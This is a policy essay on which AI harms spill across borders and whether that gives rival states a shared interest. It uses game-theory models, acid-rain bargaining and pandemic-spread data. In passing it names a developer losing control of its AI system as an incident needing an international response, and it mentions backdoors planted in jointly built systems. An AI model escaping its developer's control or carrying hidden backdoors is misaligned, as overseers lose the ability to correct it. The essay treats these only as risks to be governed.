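# Which AI harms spill across borders enough to give rival states a shared interest

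## What it means for an AI harm to cross a border

Harm from artificial intelligence (AI) spills over when it reaches a country that had no part in building or using the system responsible. For example, someone in one country might use an AI model to help design a virus that travellers then carry abroad, or an AI-written program might break into computers on several continents. Officials and researchers often argue that these spillovers give even rival states a reason to work together. Rival states are those that treat each other as military or strategic competitors, as the United States and China do today and the two Cold War blocs once did.

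At the first AI Safety Summit, held in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed that many of the dangers of AI are "inherently international in nature, and so are best addressed through international cooperation" (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

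People on different sides now make versions of this claim. *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026), a column in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes the risks of AI as "inherently shared by all humanity". In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which published the piece, went further and argued that a common sense of threat may be enough to get strategic rivals talking, citing the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation as precedents.

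American officials have been more guarded. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a new dialogue with China as a guard against shared risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same speech he warned that "our interests will not always coincide". Five months earlier he had said that America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

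### Exposure, interest and cooperation

Bessent's position is consistent, because a government can believe that a danger threatens both countries and still fear the other country more. Separating three things that are conflated in the usual argument helps explain how.

Two states have a *shared exposure* when the same harm could hurt both, whoever starts it. They have a *shared interest* when both would be better off if both took precautions than if neither did. *Cooperation* is whatever they then do about it together. The Bletchley Declaration goes directly from shared exposure to cooperation with the words "and so". A summary from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, does the same when it refers to AI failures that "create cross-border dangers that demand coordinated responses".

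Exposure to a harm does not always give rival states a shared interest in preventing it. Precautions take money and time, and in a technological race they may also cause a state to lose its lead. If a government values that lead more than the safety it would gain, it is better off with no precautions on either side, however exposed it is. Even states that share an interest may fail to cooperate, because each may hope the other will bear the burden, a problem that game theory formalizes. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, described this second problem between the US and China. Kreps told ABC News, for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also prize AI as a means of competing, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together."

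Not every AI problem calls for international action. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis et al., 2024) starts from the premise that cooperation between states is complex and costly. It identifies four things that push states towards it: cross-border externalities (costs that fall on people in other countries), the chance for companies to escape rules by moving, governments' unequal capacity to regulate, and the need for different countries' rules to fit together. Only the externalities amount to a common danger. The other three could bring friendly trading partners together but would do little to move two adversaries.

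### Four routes

An AI model is a computer program, usually created by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs such as text, images or predictions. Its weights are the numbers that record what it has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats weights as central to debates about openness because anyone who has them can reuse or modify the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks, for example by taking actions on the web, with little or no human oversight.

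Harm from AI systems can spread abroad through infection, computer networks, markets, or the transfer of a capability from one state to another.

Infection is the simplest way for an AI harm to cross a border. Suppose a small group uses an AI model to fill gaps in its laboratory knowledge and releases a contagious virus in one city. Within days, infected passengers would land in other countries, including some the group had never thought about. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), several AI companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

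On computer networks, harm crosses borders through software that many countries use. If an attacker corrupts an update to a widely used program, every customer who installs it, in any country, lets the attacker in. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), argue that the United States and China share an interest in containing AI-enabled incidents before they spread through third countries, shared software and supply chains. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a study of legal liability, adds that good regulation at home does not remove a country's exposure, because well-governed states depend on the same infrastructure as everyone else.

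Markets can spread AI harms across borders through prices. If many American funds trade using similar AI models, one piece of bad news could lead all the models to sell the same bonds. The price would drop, and a bank in Shanghai that owns the bonds would take a loss the same day, even though nobody attacked it and no faulty software reached its computers.

A capability can cross a border when a spy copies the weights of an advanced model and takes them home, or when a company trains its own model on the answers of a foreign one, a technique called distillation. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, and that China has replied that the United States wants a monopoly. Unlike a virus or a market crash, a copied model does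 no damage just by arriving. Who gets hurt depends on who holds the copy and what they do with it, and the state that took it may see the transfer as a gain.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on the judgments of 272 experts, lists disinformation and competitive pressure alongside weapons and cyberattacks among the risks that extend beyond any single country. But those who spread foreign disinformation generally want it to reach its target, which makes it a poor candidate for cooperation between rivals.

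Part of the case for treating AI as a common danger is that it moves so freely. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang 2026) points out that nuclear weapons are held by a handful of states, in known places and under chains of command, while most AI risk is not. Yang's evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many different models, where Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority by September. These figures are good evidence that AI capability spreads quickly and widely, but weaker evidence that harm does, since millions of people can use a foreign model without passing harm on to anyone else. Whether the comparison with a pathogen holds depends on the particular harm.

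### Five tests

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for when an AI incident needs an international response, a question closely related to whether its harm crosses a border. Two of the criteria concern borders directly: whether containing the incident requires international coordination, and whether permanent damage in one jurisdiction affects others. Three kinds of event trigger escalation immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm. These are AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. Of the ten incidents the paper tested, five warranted an international response, two warranted an alert and three warranted neither.

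Such a scheme is useful for deciding whom to telephone. It does not settle whether rivals would want to pick up. The theft of weights passes straight to the top of the list, yet if a rival government is the thief, it has every reason to keep quiet. Judging whether a harm gives rivals a shared interest takes questions about the two states as well as about the incident:

1. Reach: does the harm arrive without anyone sending it?
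2. Symmetry: does it hurt both sides to a similar degree?
3. Control: can the originator aim it, or protect itself from it?
4. Dependence: does one side's safety rest on the other's precautions?
5. Cost of the remedy: does cooperating give away secrets or capability?

Answering yes on reach, symmetry or dependence strengthens the case for a shared interest, while answering yes on control or the burden of the remedy weakens it.

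Harms differ in reach. Ricin, a toxin from castor beans, does not spread from person to person, so a ricin attack in one country endangers another only if someone carries the poison there. A contagious virus can cross a border without anyone intending it. Many harms fall between these two. A computer worm, for example, copies itself from machine to machine without human help, but only among machines with the flaw it exploits.

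A harm may reach both states and still benefit one of them. If a financial crash costs one country 1% of its output and its rival 5%, the first country is poorer but stronger relative to its rival, and a government that cares mainly about the rivalry may not regret the crash very much. If a harm has never happened, it is hard to measure in advance how evenly it would fall. Governments therefore act on their own guesses about who would suffer more, and those guesses may differ.

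Control over a harm has two parts, the ability to aim it and the ability to shelter from it. A state that can aim a harm has a weapon, so asking it to take precautions against that harm means asking it to give something up. Bengio and colleagues note that state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations, and an operation against a chosen target is far from a danger that all states share. A state that cannot aim a harm may still be able to shelter from it, for instance by vaccinating its own population first or by repairing its own computers. Beliefs about control also matter, because a government that wrongly thinks it could withstand an epidemic will act as though it had control, at least until the epidemic comes.

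A harm can be serious in two countries without either depending on the other to prevent it. Suppose that local criminals in each country use AI to imitate the voices of their victims' relatives. Both countries gain if both police these scams, so they have a shared interest in the sense defined above, but policing in one does almost nothing for the other, so there is nothing to negotiate. By contrast, one careless laboratory handling dangerous viruses could start a global pandemic. This is a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on whoever takes the least care. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) analyses AI safety as a benefit that all countries enjoy once anyone provides it, a description that fits laboratory safety much better than the policing of scams.

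Even when a harm passes every other test for a shared interest, the risks of working together can undo that interest. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined what a state might lose by doing safety research with a competitor. Some safety techniques also make models perform better, so sharing them strengthens the other side. Tests of whether a model could help build biological or nuclear weapons involve sensitive security information that a partner could learn. A partner might also plant a backdoor, or hidden means of access, in systems that the two sides build together. Bucknall and colleagues judged two areas particularly well suited to cooperation: shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI. They did not set out to measure the benefits, so their ranking reflects only the risks. Their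 work nonetheless suggests that biological weapons, which are among the dangers most likely to threaten both rivals, are also an area in which sharing information reveals the most.

### Talk, information, restraint

Cooperation between states varies in degree, and a summit photograph is weak evidence that there is much of it. Dividing cooperation into three levels makes it possible to compare cases as different as Cold War air pollution and present-day AI.

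*Talk* means meeting and issuing declarations. In the Bletchley Declaration, for example, the signatories resolved to cooperate "as appropriate" and to meet again, but none accepted a limit on what its laboratories could build. *Information* means telling each other what has happened. The World Health Organization's rules, which Gomez and colleagues took as a model for their own immediate triggers, require governments to report even a single case of smallpox. An incident channel, an agreed line for one government to warn another of a serious event, serves the same purpose, but it counts as information only once governments send warnings through it. *Restraint* means changing conduct, such as making companies hold back a dangerous model or closing an unsafe laboratory.

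In November 2026, Bessent disclosed an understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This understanding is only a promise of restraint until conduct changes.

The three levels are ordered from less to more cooperation, but not always from easy to hard, and sharing information can be the hardest. Zhang and Du observe that whoever reports a failure makes the wider system safer but bears the burden alone, and may show attackers where the weak points are. If the report goes to a rival, that rival may be one of those attackers. A state might therefore find it easier to give up a practice it hardly values than to admit to its main competitor that one of its systems has failed.

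## When theory says a common danger leads rivals to cooperate

Whether a shared danger becomes a shared interest depends on how much a precaution costs, how well it protects the country that takes it, and how much of that protection reaches the rival. In a simple model, two rival states each decide whether to make their AI companies take some precaution, such as screening out users who want help with dangerous viruses. The precaution costs a state *c* and prevents harm worth *b* at home and *s* × *b* in the other country, where *s* is the spillover share. If *s* is 0.5, a precaution that saves one state 10 billion dollars also saves its rival 5 billion.

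### Two states, one precaution

A state that considers only its own costs and benefits will take the precaution without an agreement if *b* > *c*. If both states take it, each bears a cost of *c* and receives *b* from its own effort and *s* × *b* from its rival's, so each gains overall if *b*(1 + *s*) > *c*. An agreement therefore helps only when *b* < *c* < *b*(1 + *s*). If the cost is below that range, each state acts anyway. If it is above, joint action costs each state more than it brings, even if both keep their word.

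Let *b* be 6 and *c* be 8, with a spillover share of 0.5. If both states act, each gets 6 + 3 − 8 = 1. If only one acts, it gets 6 − 8 = −2 and its rival gets 3. If neither acts, both get 0. Each state does better by holding back whatever the other does, because it gets 3 instead of 1 if the rival acts, and 0 instead of −2 if the rival does not. Yet both do better if both act than if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the usual formal model of states that have a shared interest but fail to cooperate.

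If the share falls to 0.2, joint action gives each state 6 + 1.2 − 8 = −0.8. The danger still crosses the border and each state still benefits from the other's care, but neither has a reason to want a treaty. At a cost of 8, each state gains from joint action only if the share is above one third. That threshold falls to one sixth at a cost of 7 and rises to one half at a cost of 9. Anything that raises the cost of cooperation, including the leaks of sensitive knowledge that worried Bucknall and colleagues, therefore raises the spillover needed for a shared interest.

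Real governments would have to guess these numbers. A government that thought shares of 0.5 and 0.2 equally likely would expect to gain only 0.1 from joint action. A rival that was sure the share was 0.2 would refuse, and the two could go on disagreeing until the harm occurred.

If the benefit at home rises to 9, each state gains 1 by acting alone, so it will act without any agreement and a treaty would only record what would have happened anyway. This may be common. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, noted that the few studies measuring the effects of environmental treaties found pollution cuts close to what countries would have made out of self-interest. The examples included the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer and is one of the precedents Greminger cited for cooperation on AI. Such studies have to estimate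 what governments would have done without a treaty, which nobody can observe, but they are still a reason not to count every well-kept treaty as a success for cooperation.

Declarations are an even weaker sign, because signing one requires so little of a state. When Finus wrote, the framework convention on climate change, which stated a concern and an intention, had 186 parties. Only 38 industrialized countries had originally accepted emissions limits under the later Kyoto Protocol.

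A prisoner's dilemma can also arise without spillover. Suppose that no harm crosses the border, that the precaution costs 5 in money and delay, and that a state taking it alone also loses a technological lead, which lowers its payoff by 3 and raises its rival's by 3. If both act, each gets 6 − 5 = +1. A state that acts alone gets 6 − 5 − 3 = −2, and its rival gets +3. These are the same payoffs as at a spillover share of 0.5. Two states could therefore gain from slowing down together even if neither's accidents would harm the other, so an argument that a race makes both sides careless does not establish that AI harms cross borders.

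### When the harm flows mostly one way

So far the two states have been symmetric. Suppose instead that the wind carries most of one country's smoke over its neighbour and brings little back, so that the upwind state's precautions have a spillover share of 0.9 and the downwind state's a share of 0.1. With *b* still at 6 and *c* at 8, if both act, the downwind state gets 6 + 5.4 − 8 = +3.4 and the upwind state gets 6 + 0.6 − 8 = −1.4. The upwind state will refuse unless its neighbour pays it at least 1.4.

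The two countries would gain more if the downwind state took no precautions and paid the upwind state to act alone, because the downwind state's precautions cost 8 and bring the two together only 6.6. This would raise their combined gain from 2 to 3.4, and any payment between 2 and 5.4 would leave both better off than if neither acted.

The Swedish economist Karl-Göran Mäler calculated a European version of this bargain in "The acid rain game" (1989). As Andersson (1990) reports in *Government Failure*, Mäler found that full cooperation would have greatly benefited Europe as a whole, but that some countries that mainly exported their pollution would have needed compensation.

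Kaitala, Mäler and Tulkens (1993), in *The acid rain game as a resource allocation process*, simulated sulphur negotiations between Finland, Russia and Estonia. In the best joint plan, emissions fell by 76.6% in Russia's Kola region and by 44.2% in Estonia. Northern Finland, whose emissions reached none of the other regions, made no cuts. The plan saved the three countries a total of 688 million Finnish marks, but Estonia would have lost from it without transfers, which came to 297 million.

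The simulation also illustrates why such payments are hard to negotiate. When Kaitala and colleagues doubled the damage that each unit of sulphur did in Estonia, the payment Estonia received fell, because it now had more reason to want clean air for itself. A country in that position gains by understating how much it suffers. Andersson raised the same worry about countries that pretend to care little for the environment to attract aid. This incentive fits the conclusion of Mäler (1990), in *International Environmental Problems*, that the main obstacle in one-way cases is informational.

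Rivals also have trouble finding an acceptable form of compensation. Andersson observed that victims of pollution had often given trade or military concessions instead of money. That is convenient between friendly neighbours, but such concessions are among the things the United States and China are least willing to give each other. For most AI harms, a one-way spillover therefore gives them a poorer starting point for cooperation than one that harms both equally, even if the total damage is the same.

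### Agreements with no one to enforce them

Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma could sign a contract and have a court punish whoever broke it, but states have no court with that power. As the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) explains, an injured country can take an offender to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender defend itself there or accept the penalty. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) pointed out that, without a central authority, states that face a prisoner's dilemma only once will fail to secure the common good.

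States usually face each other more than once, though, and the prospect of future dealings can take the place of a court in enforcing an agreement. Suppose that each state takes precautions as long as the other does and stops for good if the other cheats. At a spillover share of 0.5, a state that keeps its word gets +1 in every round, while a cheat gets +3 once and 0 from then on. If a state values a gain in the next round at two thirds of the same gain now, the endless series of +1s is worth 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + ... = 3, the same as the reward for cheating. Cooperation therefore holds if each state values the next round at least two thirds as much as the current one.

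A larger spillover lowers the weight a government must place on the future to keep its promise, because a government that cheats loses more when the other side stops taking precautions. If the spillover share is 1, a weight of 1/3 is enough. As the share falls towards 1/3, the required weight rises towards 1, and only a government that cared about the distant future as much as the present would keep its promise. Rivals can therefore have a shared interest that is too small to support an agreement.

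Slow detection has a similar effect. If a state that cheats can collect +3 for two rounds before the other state notices, the weight on the future must be at least about 0.82. Governments therefore have to be more patient to sustain a precaution inside a company's computers, where outsiders may not notice a lapse for months, than one that inspectors can check from the street.

Repetition also encourages cooperation much less if everyone knows when it will end. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), two people who play a prisoner's dilemma three times lose 15 each if they always cheat and only 3 each if they always cooperate. But nobody can punish cheating in the final round, so both cheat then. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the second round, and therefore none in the first. A government that believes the first country to build a sufficiently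 powerful AI will win the contest for good is in something like this position, because it expects a final round.

The threat of punishment is weakened by the fact that, after one side has cheated, both would gain by forgetting about it and starting again. A cheat who expects forgiveness has little to fear. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) looked for agreements that would also survive this temptation, and proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. Depending on the problem, three countries may be too many, or 200 may be few enough. In principle, then, it helps if two states hold most of the power over a problem.

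Some treaties change the payoffs instead of relying on patience. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, described how the Montreal Protocol threatened trade sanctions against countries that stayed outside once enough others had joined. Each new member made staying out more expensive. Barrett's account gives the treaty more credit than the studies in Finus's survey do, although both could be right if the sanctions mattered most to countries that joined later. Anomaly added that substitutes for the banned chemicals were fairly cheap, which made agreement easier. Sanctions would be harder to use between the United States and China, since each already restricts trade with the other because of their rivalry and would have to convince the other that good behaviour would lift some of the restrictions.

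### Relative gains

These calculations assume that a government cares only about its own payoff. A government that sees the other as a military competitor may also care about who comes out ahead. Suppose each state adds to its payoff half the difference between that payoff and its rival's. Mutual precautions are still worth +1, because both states get the same payoff. Cheating is now worth 3 plus half of the 5-point gap between +3 and −2, or 5.5. The minimum weight that each side must put on future payoffs to keep cooperating rises from 2/3 to about 0.82.

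Uneven bargains are harder to reach when states worry about falling behind their rivals. If the spillover shares are 0.8 and 0.4, both above one third, joint action gains one state 2.8 and the other 0.4. But if the second state subtracts half of the 2.4 by which it falls behind, it counts a loss of 0.8 and refuses. It would agree only if its rival paid it at least 0.4.

Political scientists have long disputed how much fear of rivals' gains keeps states from cooperating. Realists hold that it often does. Neoliberal institutionalists hold that states mostly pursue their own gains, so well-designed institutions can bring them together. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal accepted the realist claim for two states and used it to explain why world politics so often resembles a prisoner's dilemma. But Snidal argued that concern about rivals' gains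 matters much less if the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less again when there are more than two competitors.

The model partly supports Snidal's point about situations that begin as something easier than a prisoner's dilemma. When *b* is 9, each state would act alone if it had no concern for relative gains. Suppose both states have the same concern for relative gains as before. A state that acts alone still gains 1, but its rival gains 4.5 for free, and subtracting half of that gap turns the +1 into −0.75. The situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma, though a mild one, since a weight on the future of only 0.12 is enough to sustain cooperation. Rivalry does the most damage when the shared interest is already weak.

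Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, also from 1991, shifted attention from what states want to the circumstances they face. In Powell's model, a state worries about its rival's gains when the rival could use them to win a war. When fighting costs too much to be worthwhile, that worry fades and cooperation becomes possible, even though the states themselves haven't changed.

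In the exchange *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), the realist Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. He thought Powell's model was constructive but said it left out other reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains.

The AI rivalry is close to a contest between two states, the case where Snidal conceded most to the realists, and Bessent's remark that the biggest risk is China getting ahead is a relative-gains concern. Whether Powell's condition holds depends on the precaution. Stopping a laboratory from leaking a virus gives neither side anything it could use in a conflict, but holding back a model that could be used in cyberattacks affects what each side could do in one, so a government is likely to look much harder at who gives up more.

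### Weakest links and best shots

In the model, each state's precautions add to the other's. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that protection can combine in other ways. The weakest-link rule fits the careless virus laboratory. Under a best-shot rule, everyone gets as much protection as the most capable member of the group provides, and the others' efforts are wasted.

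Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* sorts global problems in this way. According to Anomaly, Barrett's example of a best-shot problem is building a system to deflect an asteroid, which one country could do for the whole world. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, because the disease can return from any country that fails to eliminate it. Repairing the ozone layer and slowing climate change depend on summed effort, so most large countries must take part, but a country as small as Monaco need not.

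The table gives one state's payoffs under each rule. The precaution costs 8, and full protection is worth 9 to each state.

| What the two states do | Summed effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the precaution | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| This state alone takes it | −2 | −8 | +1 |
| Only the rival takes it | +3 | 0 | +9 |
| Neither takes it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Joint action is worth the same in all three columns, but the obstacle to it differs. Under summed effort, a state does better by cheating even when it is certain its rival will act. Under the best-shot rule, either state would act if it had to, but each would much prefer the other to act instead.

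In a weakest-link problem, neither state gains by cheating, since a state that breaks its word drops from +1 to 0. But doubt about the rival can still prevent cooperation. A state that takes the precaution alone bears its cost of 8 for no benefit, so it needs to be at least 8/9, or about 89%, sure that its rival will take it too. If the precaution cost only 2, the state would need to be just 22% sure. Evidence that the rival is really taking precautions can therefore solve a weakest-link problem, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma such evidence only makes it possible to punish cheating.

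Doubt about what others will do can undermine cooperation even when everyone would gain from it. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) argues that controlling an epidemic is a weakest-link problem and describes experiments with groups of eight. Each person chose a number from 1 to 7, representing how strictly a country controls the virus. If everyone chose 7, each received 130 points. Choosing 1 earned 70 whatever the others did, but choosing 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10. Everyone would have done best if all had chosen 7, yet over repeated rounds the average choice fell below 2, and the lowest number in the group quickly approached 1.

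Caparrós and Finus attributed this to the fear of mistakes. If the others will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is the better choice only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above 50%. With seven others acting independently, each must be about 91% likely to choose 7. With a single partner, just over 50% is enough. Two rivals could therefore cooperate with less trust in each other than a large group of friendly countries would need.

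Other experiments had come out better. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding (benefiting from others' efforts without contributing) under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Their results probably differ from those in the groups of eight because their players moved in turn, so the second could see what the first had done. The failure in the groups of eight was also not free riding, since people there held back out of caution and gained nothing by it.

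Formal agreements helped too. In another version of the groups-of-eight experiment, players could form a team in which the lowest number any member proposed became every member's choice, so no one in the team could lose by being more careful than the rest. People who had offered to join confirmed it about 90% of the time, and the lowest numbers typically ended up between 4 and 7. The rules of the experiment carried out the team's choice automatically. No treaty between rivals can do that, and inspection, the nearest substitute, is weaker.

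Even perfect trust does not help if the two sides want different levels of safety. In a weakest-link problem, the state that wants the least sets the level for both, because nobody can force it to do more and the other gains nothing by going further alone. Caparrós and Finus showed that payments from the states that want more can fix this, and that such deals are most stable when a few states care much more than the rest. They also found, as Barrett had in other settings, that agreements tend to be stable under the conditions in which they achieve little.

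### What enemies have in common

Cold War strategists applied this reasoning to states preparing to destroy each other. In a 1960 paper later reprinted in *Daedalus*, the economist Schelling (2005) urged governments to explore "military collaboration with potential enemies" that would make war less likely or less violent. Schelling's 1961 *The Future of Arms Control* starts from the idea that even war is not a zero-sum game, because one side's loss is not always the other's gain. In the same year, Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote in *Strategy and Arms Control* that the essence of arms control is "the recognition of the common interest".

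Accidents are the clearest case. If one side's faulty radar shows an attack that is not happening and its commanders launch missiles in reply, both countries are destroyed. Each side's safety depends on the other's warning system, as in a weakest-link problem, and neither gains from the other's radar being unreliable. A state could therefore want its enemy's equipment to work better even if the two remain just as hostile.

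Schelling argued that rivals' common interests are part of their conflict. In a later preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, he recalled a former British defence minister who had always known that enemies could have common interests, but had thought they were separate from the conflict until he read the book.

Because the two are so closely joined, a government can also use a common danger as leverage. The same book describes how a state can deliberately let the risk of an unwanted war grow and wait for its opponent to back down first. This works as a threat because both states share the danger.

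Less dramatic leverage comes from the bargaining itself. In the upwind-downwind case, the upwind state needs a payment of 2 to cover its losses, but it can hold out for nearly 5.4. Andersson showed that this can happen even between two identical countries. In one of his examples, each country would gain 1 if both promised to cut pollution. But the second does better by refusing to promise, letting the first clean up, and then charging the first to do the same. The first then gains 0.8 and the second gains 1.2. If the countries could not pay each other, both would make the promise. Side payments therefore make a deal possible when pollution flows one way, but they also tempt states to exploit each other when they are equally placed.

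Holding out for concessions works best for a government that others believe would go without the precaution. A state that would take it anyway cannot credibly threaten to stop, so its rival has no reason to offer anything in return. Patience helps keep agreements going, but it also gives states more reason to hold out, because those that care about the future place more value on good terms that will last. If the United States said it feared an AI-assisted epidemic more than China did, China could reasonably ask for something, such as access to advanced chips, in return for precautions it already half wanted to take.

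## How far an engineered pathogen would spread

Nobody has shown that an engineered pathogen has ever caused a large epidemic, so estimates of how far one would spread rely on outbreaks of other diseases. Those outbreaks are a good guide to where it would travel, because any virus that passes easily between people spreads along the routes they travel, whether or not it was engineered. They are less useful for estimating how often a release would become an epidemic, because researchers mostly study diseases that spread widely, and an engineered virus might infect a few dozen people and die out.

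### Distance in passengers

In 2013 Dirk Brockmann and Dirk Helbing proposed measuring how close two cities are by the air traffic between them. If a share *P* of the passengers leaving one city fly to another, the "effective distance" between them is 1 − ln *P*. A city that receives 10% of the passengers is at a distance of 3.3, and one that receives 0.1% is at 7.9, even if it is much nearer on the map. The distances of connecting flights add up, so two legs that each carry half of the departing passengers total 3.4, slightly more than a direct flight that carries 10%.

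*Saving Human Lives* (2014) describes how a pandemic that looks scattered on an ordinary map becomes a wave moving outward at a constant speed when plotted by effective distance from its origin. Anyone who knows the speed can estimate when the disease will arrive in each place. According to *Networked Infectiousness* (2025), the speed depends on the disease, not on where the outbreak began. Researchers can also use the method in reverse to find the origin of an outbreak that went unnoticed at first, though this doesn't identify who was responsible.

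Effective distance can differ by direction. *Massive parallelization boosts big Bayesian multidimensional scaling* (2019), which uses a network of 4,069 airports and 25,453 direct connections, gives the example of New York and the Solomon Islands. Few people who leave New York are going to the islands, so a disease that started in New York would probably take longer to reach the islands than one going the other way. The United States and China are both large travel hubs, so neither is protected by a lack of visitors as the islands are.

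*The effect of travel restrictions* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020) simulated the early spread of COVID-19 between more than 3,200 areas in about 200 countries. It estimated that, before China closed off Wuhan, 4.7% of infected travelers leaving mainland China went to the United States. At that rate, 15 infected travelers give an even chance that at least one lands there, and 50 give a 91% chance. These odds assume that travelers are independent, so families flying together would lower them a little. The model estimated that the virus had entered other countries about 101 times by February 1, 2020, even if controls in China had halved its transmission. By March 3, officials had confirmed cases in 72 countries outside China.

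### What travel bans bought

China stopped travel out of Wuhan on January 23, 2020. Chinazzi and colleagues found that this delayed the epidemic elsewhere in China by only three to five days, because the virus had already spread beyond the city. They estimate a median of about 7,500 infections in the rest of mainland China the day before the ban. The ban cut imported cases abroad by 77% in early February, but they began to climb again within two to three weeks as infected people flew out of Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Tian reports in *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days* that travel restrictions came too late to keep the virus from reaching 262 Chinese cities within 28 days.

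Such strict measures delay an epidemic so little because infections grow exponentially. Infections were doubling about every 4.2 days. A country that turns away nine in ten infected travelers gains only the time the epidemic takes to grow tenfold, which is 3.3 doublings, or about 14 days. Turning away 99 in 100 gains about 28 days.

Other models produce similar results. The table adds estimates from two reviews. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* covers COVID-19, and *Lessons from past pandemics* covers the 2009 influenza pandemic in Hong Kong.

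| Restriction | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Closing Wuhan, January 2020 | 3 to 5 days in the rest of China | Chinazzi and colleagues |
| Closing Wuhan, other studies | 2 to 3 days in the rest of China | *Early Insights* |
| 90% less travel to and from mainland China | At most 2 weeks, for the epidemic in mainland China | Chinazzi and colleagues |
| Bans on travel from China, 2020 | 9 days for South America, 11 for Africa | *Early Insights* |
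| 99% less air travel to Hong Kong from infected regions, 2009 | Up to 2 weeks | *Lessons from past pandemics* |
| The same, with land travel from China also restricted | About 3.5 weeks | *Lessons from past pandemics* |

All of these figures come from models, because nobody can observe the same pandemic without the ban. In the Hong Kong study, even the 99% restriction reduced the size of the epidemic by less than 10%.

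Slowing transmission worked much better than restricting travel. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that with 90% less travel and no change in transmission, other countries would still detect 35 imported cases a day by March 1. If isolation and changes in behavior also halved transmission, the number would stay below ten. A government therefore has little power to keep a contagious virus out for long, but it can do a good deal to slow the spread after the virus arrives.

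### Who died

Deaths vary much more between countries than exposure does. The World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would normally have, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*. These excess deaths include people with undiagnosed infections and people who died of other causes because hospitals were full. The United Nations reported that about 84% occurred in South-East Asia, Europe and the Americas, and ten countries accounted for 68%.

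The WHO estimated roughly 930,000 excess deaths in the United States, or about 280 for every 100,000 residents over the two years, according to Oman Observer's *Covid death toll far exceeds reported by countries*. Its estimate for China was minus 2 per 100,000, the South China Morning Post reported, meaning about as many people died as in normal times. China, where doctors first found the disease, appears to have lost far fewer people than the United States, its main rival.

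There are good reasons not to take these numbers literally and conclude that China is like the upwind state in the acid rain game, whose precautions mostly protect its neighbors. The estimates end in December 2021, a year before China gave up its strict controls and the virus spread through its population. They also leave out the burden of the controls. China kept deaths low by confining whole cities, and a government that would have to do so again would have strong reasons to stop the next outbreak before it started.

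The death figures are also disputed. According to Devex, India had reported 481,000 COVID-19 deaths, while the WHO estimated 4.74 million excess deaths there, and India asked the WHO to withhold its estimates for ten years. India's health ministry said that China and five other countries had also questioned the method. Researchers writing for Think Global Health put the worldwide toll at over 18 million, higher than the WHO's estimate, while governments had reported nearly 6 million. So even after a pandemic, rival governments may disagree about who suffered more.

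### What AI adds

AI has little effect on how far a virus travels, but it could let more people make one. This is why the safeguards that Bengio and colleagues described matter outside the countries where the AI companies operate. The best public evidence on how much the models help is a trial from the summer of 2025.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Each worked alone over eight weeks on five tasks that together simulated the process of making a virus. The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen participants the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

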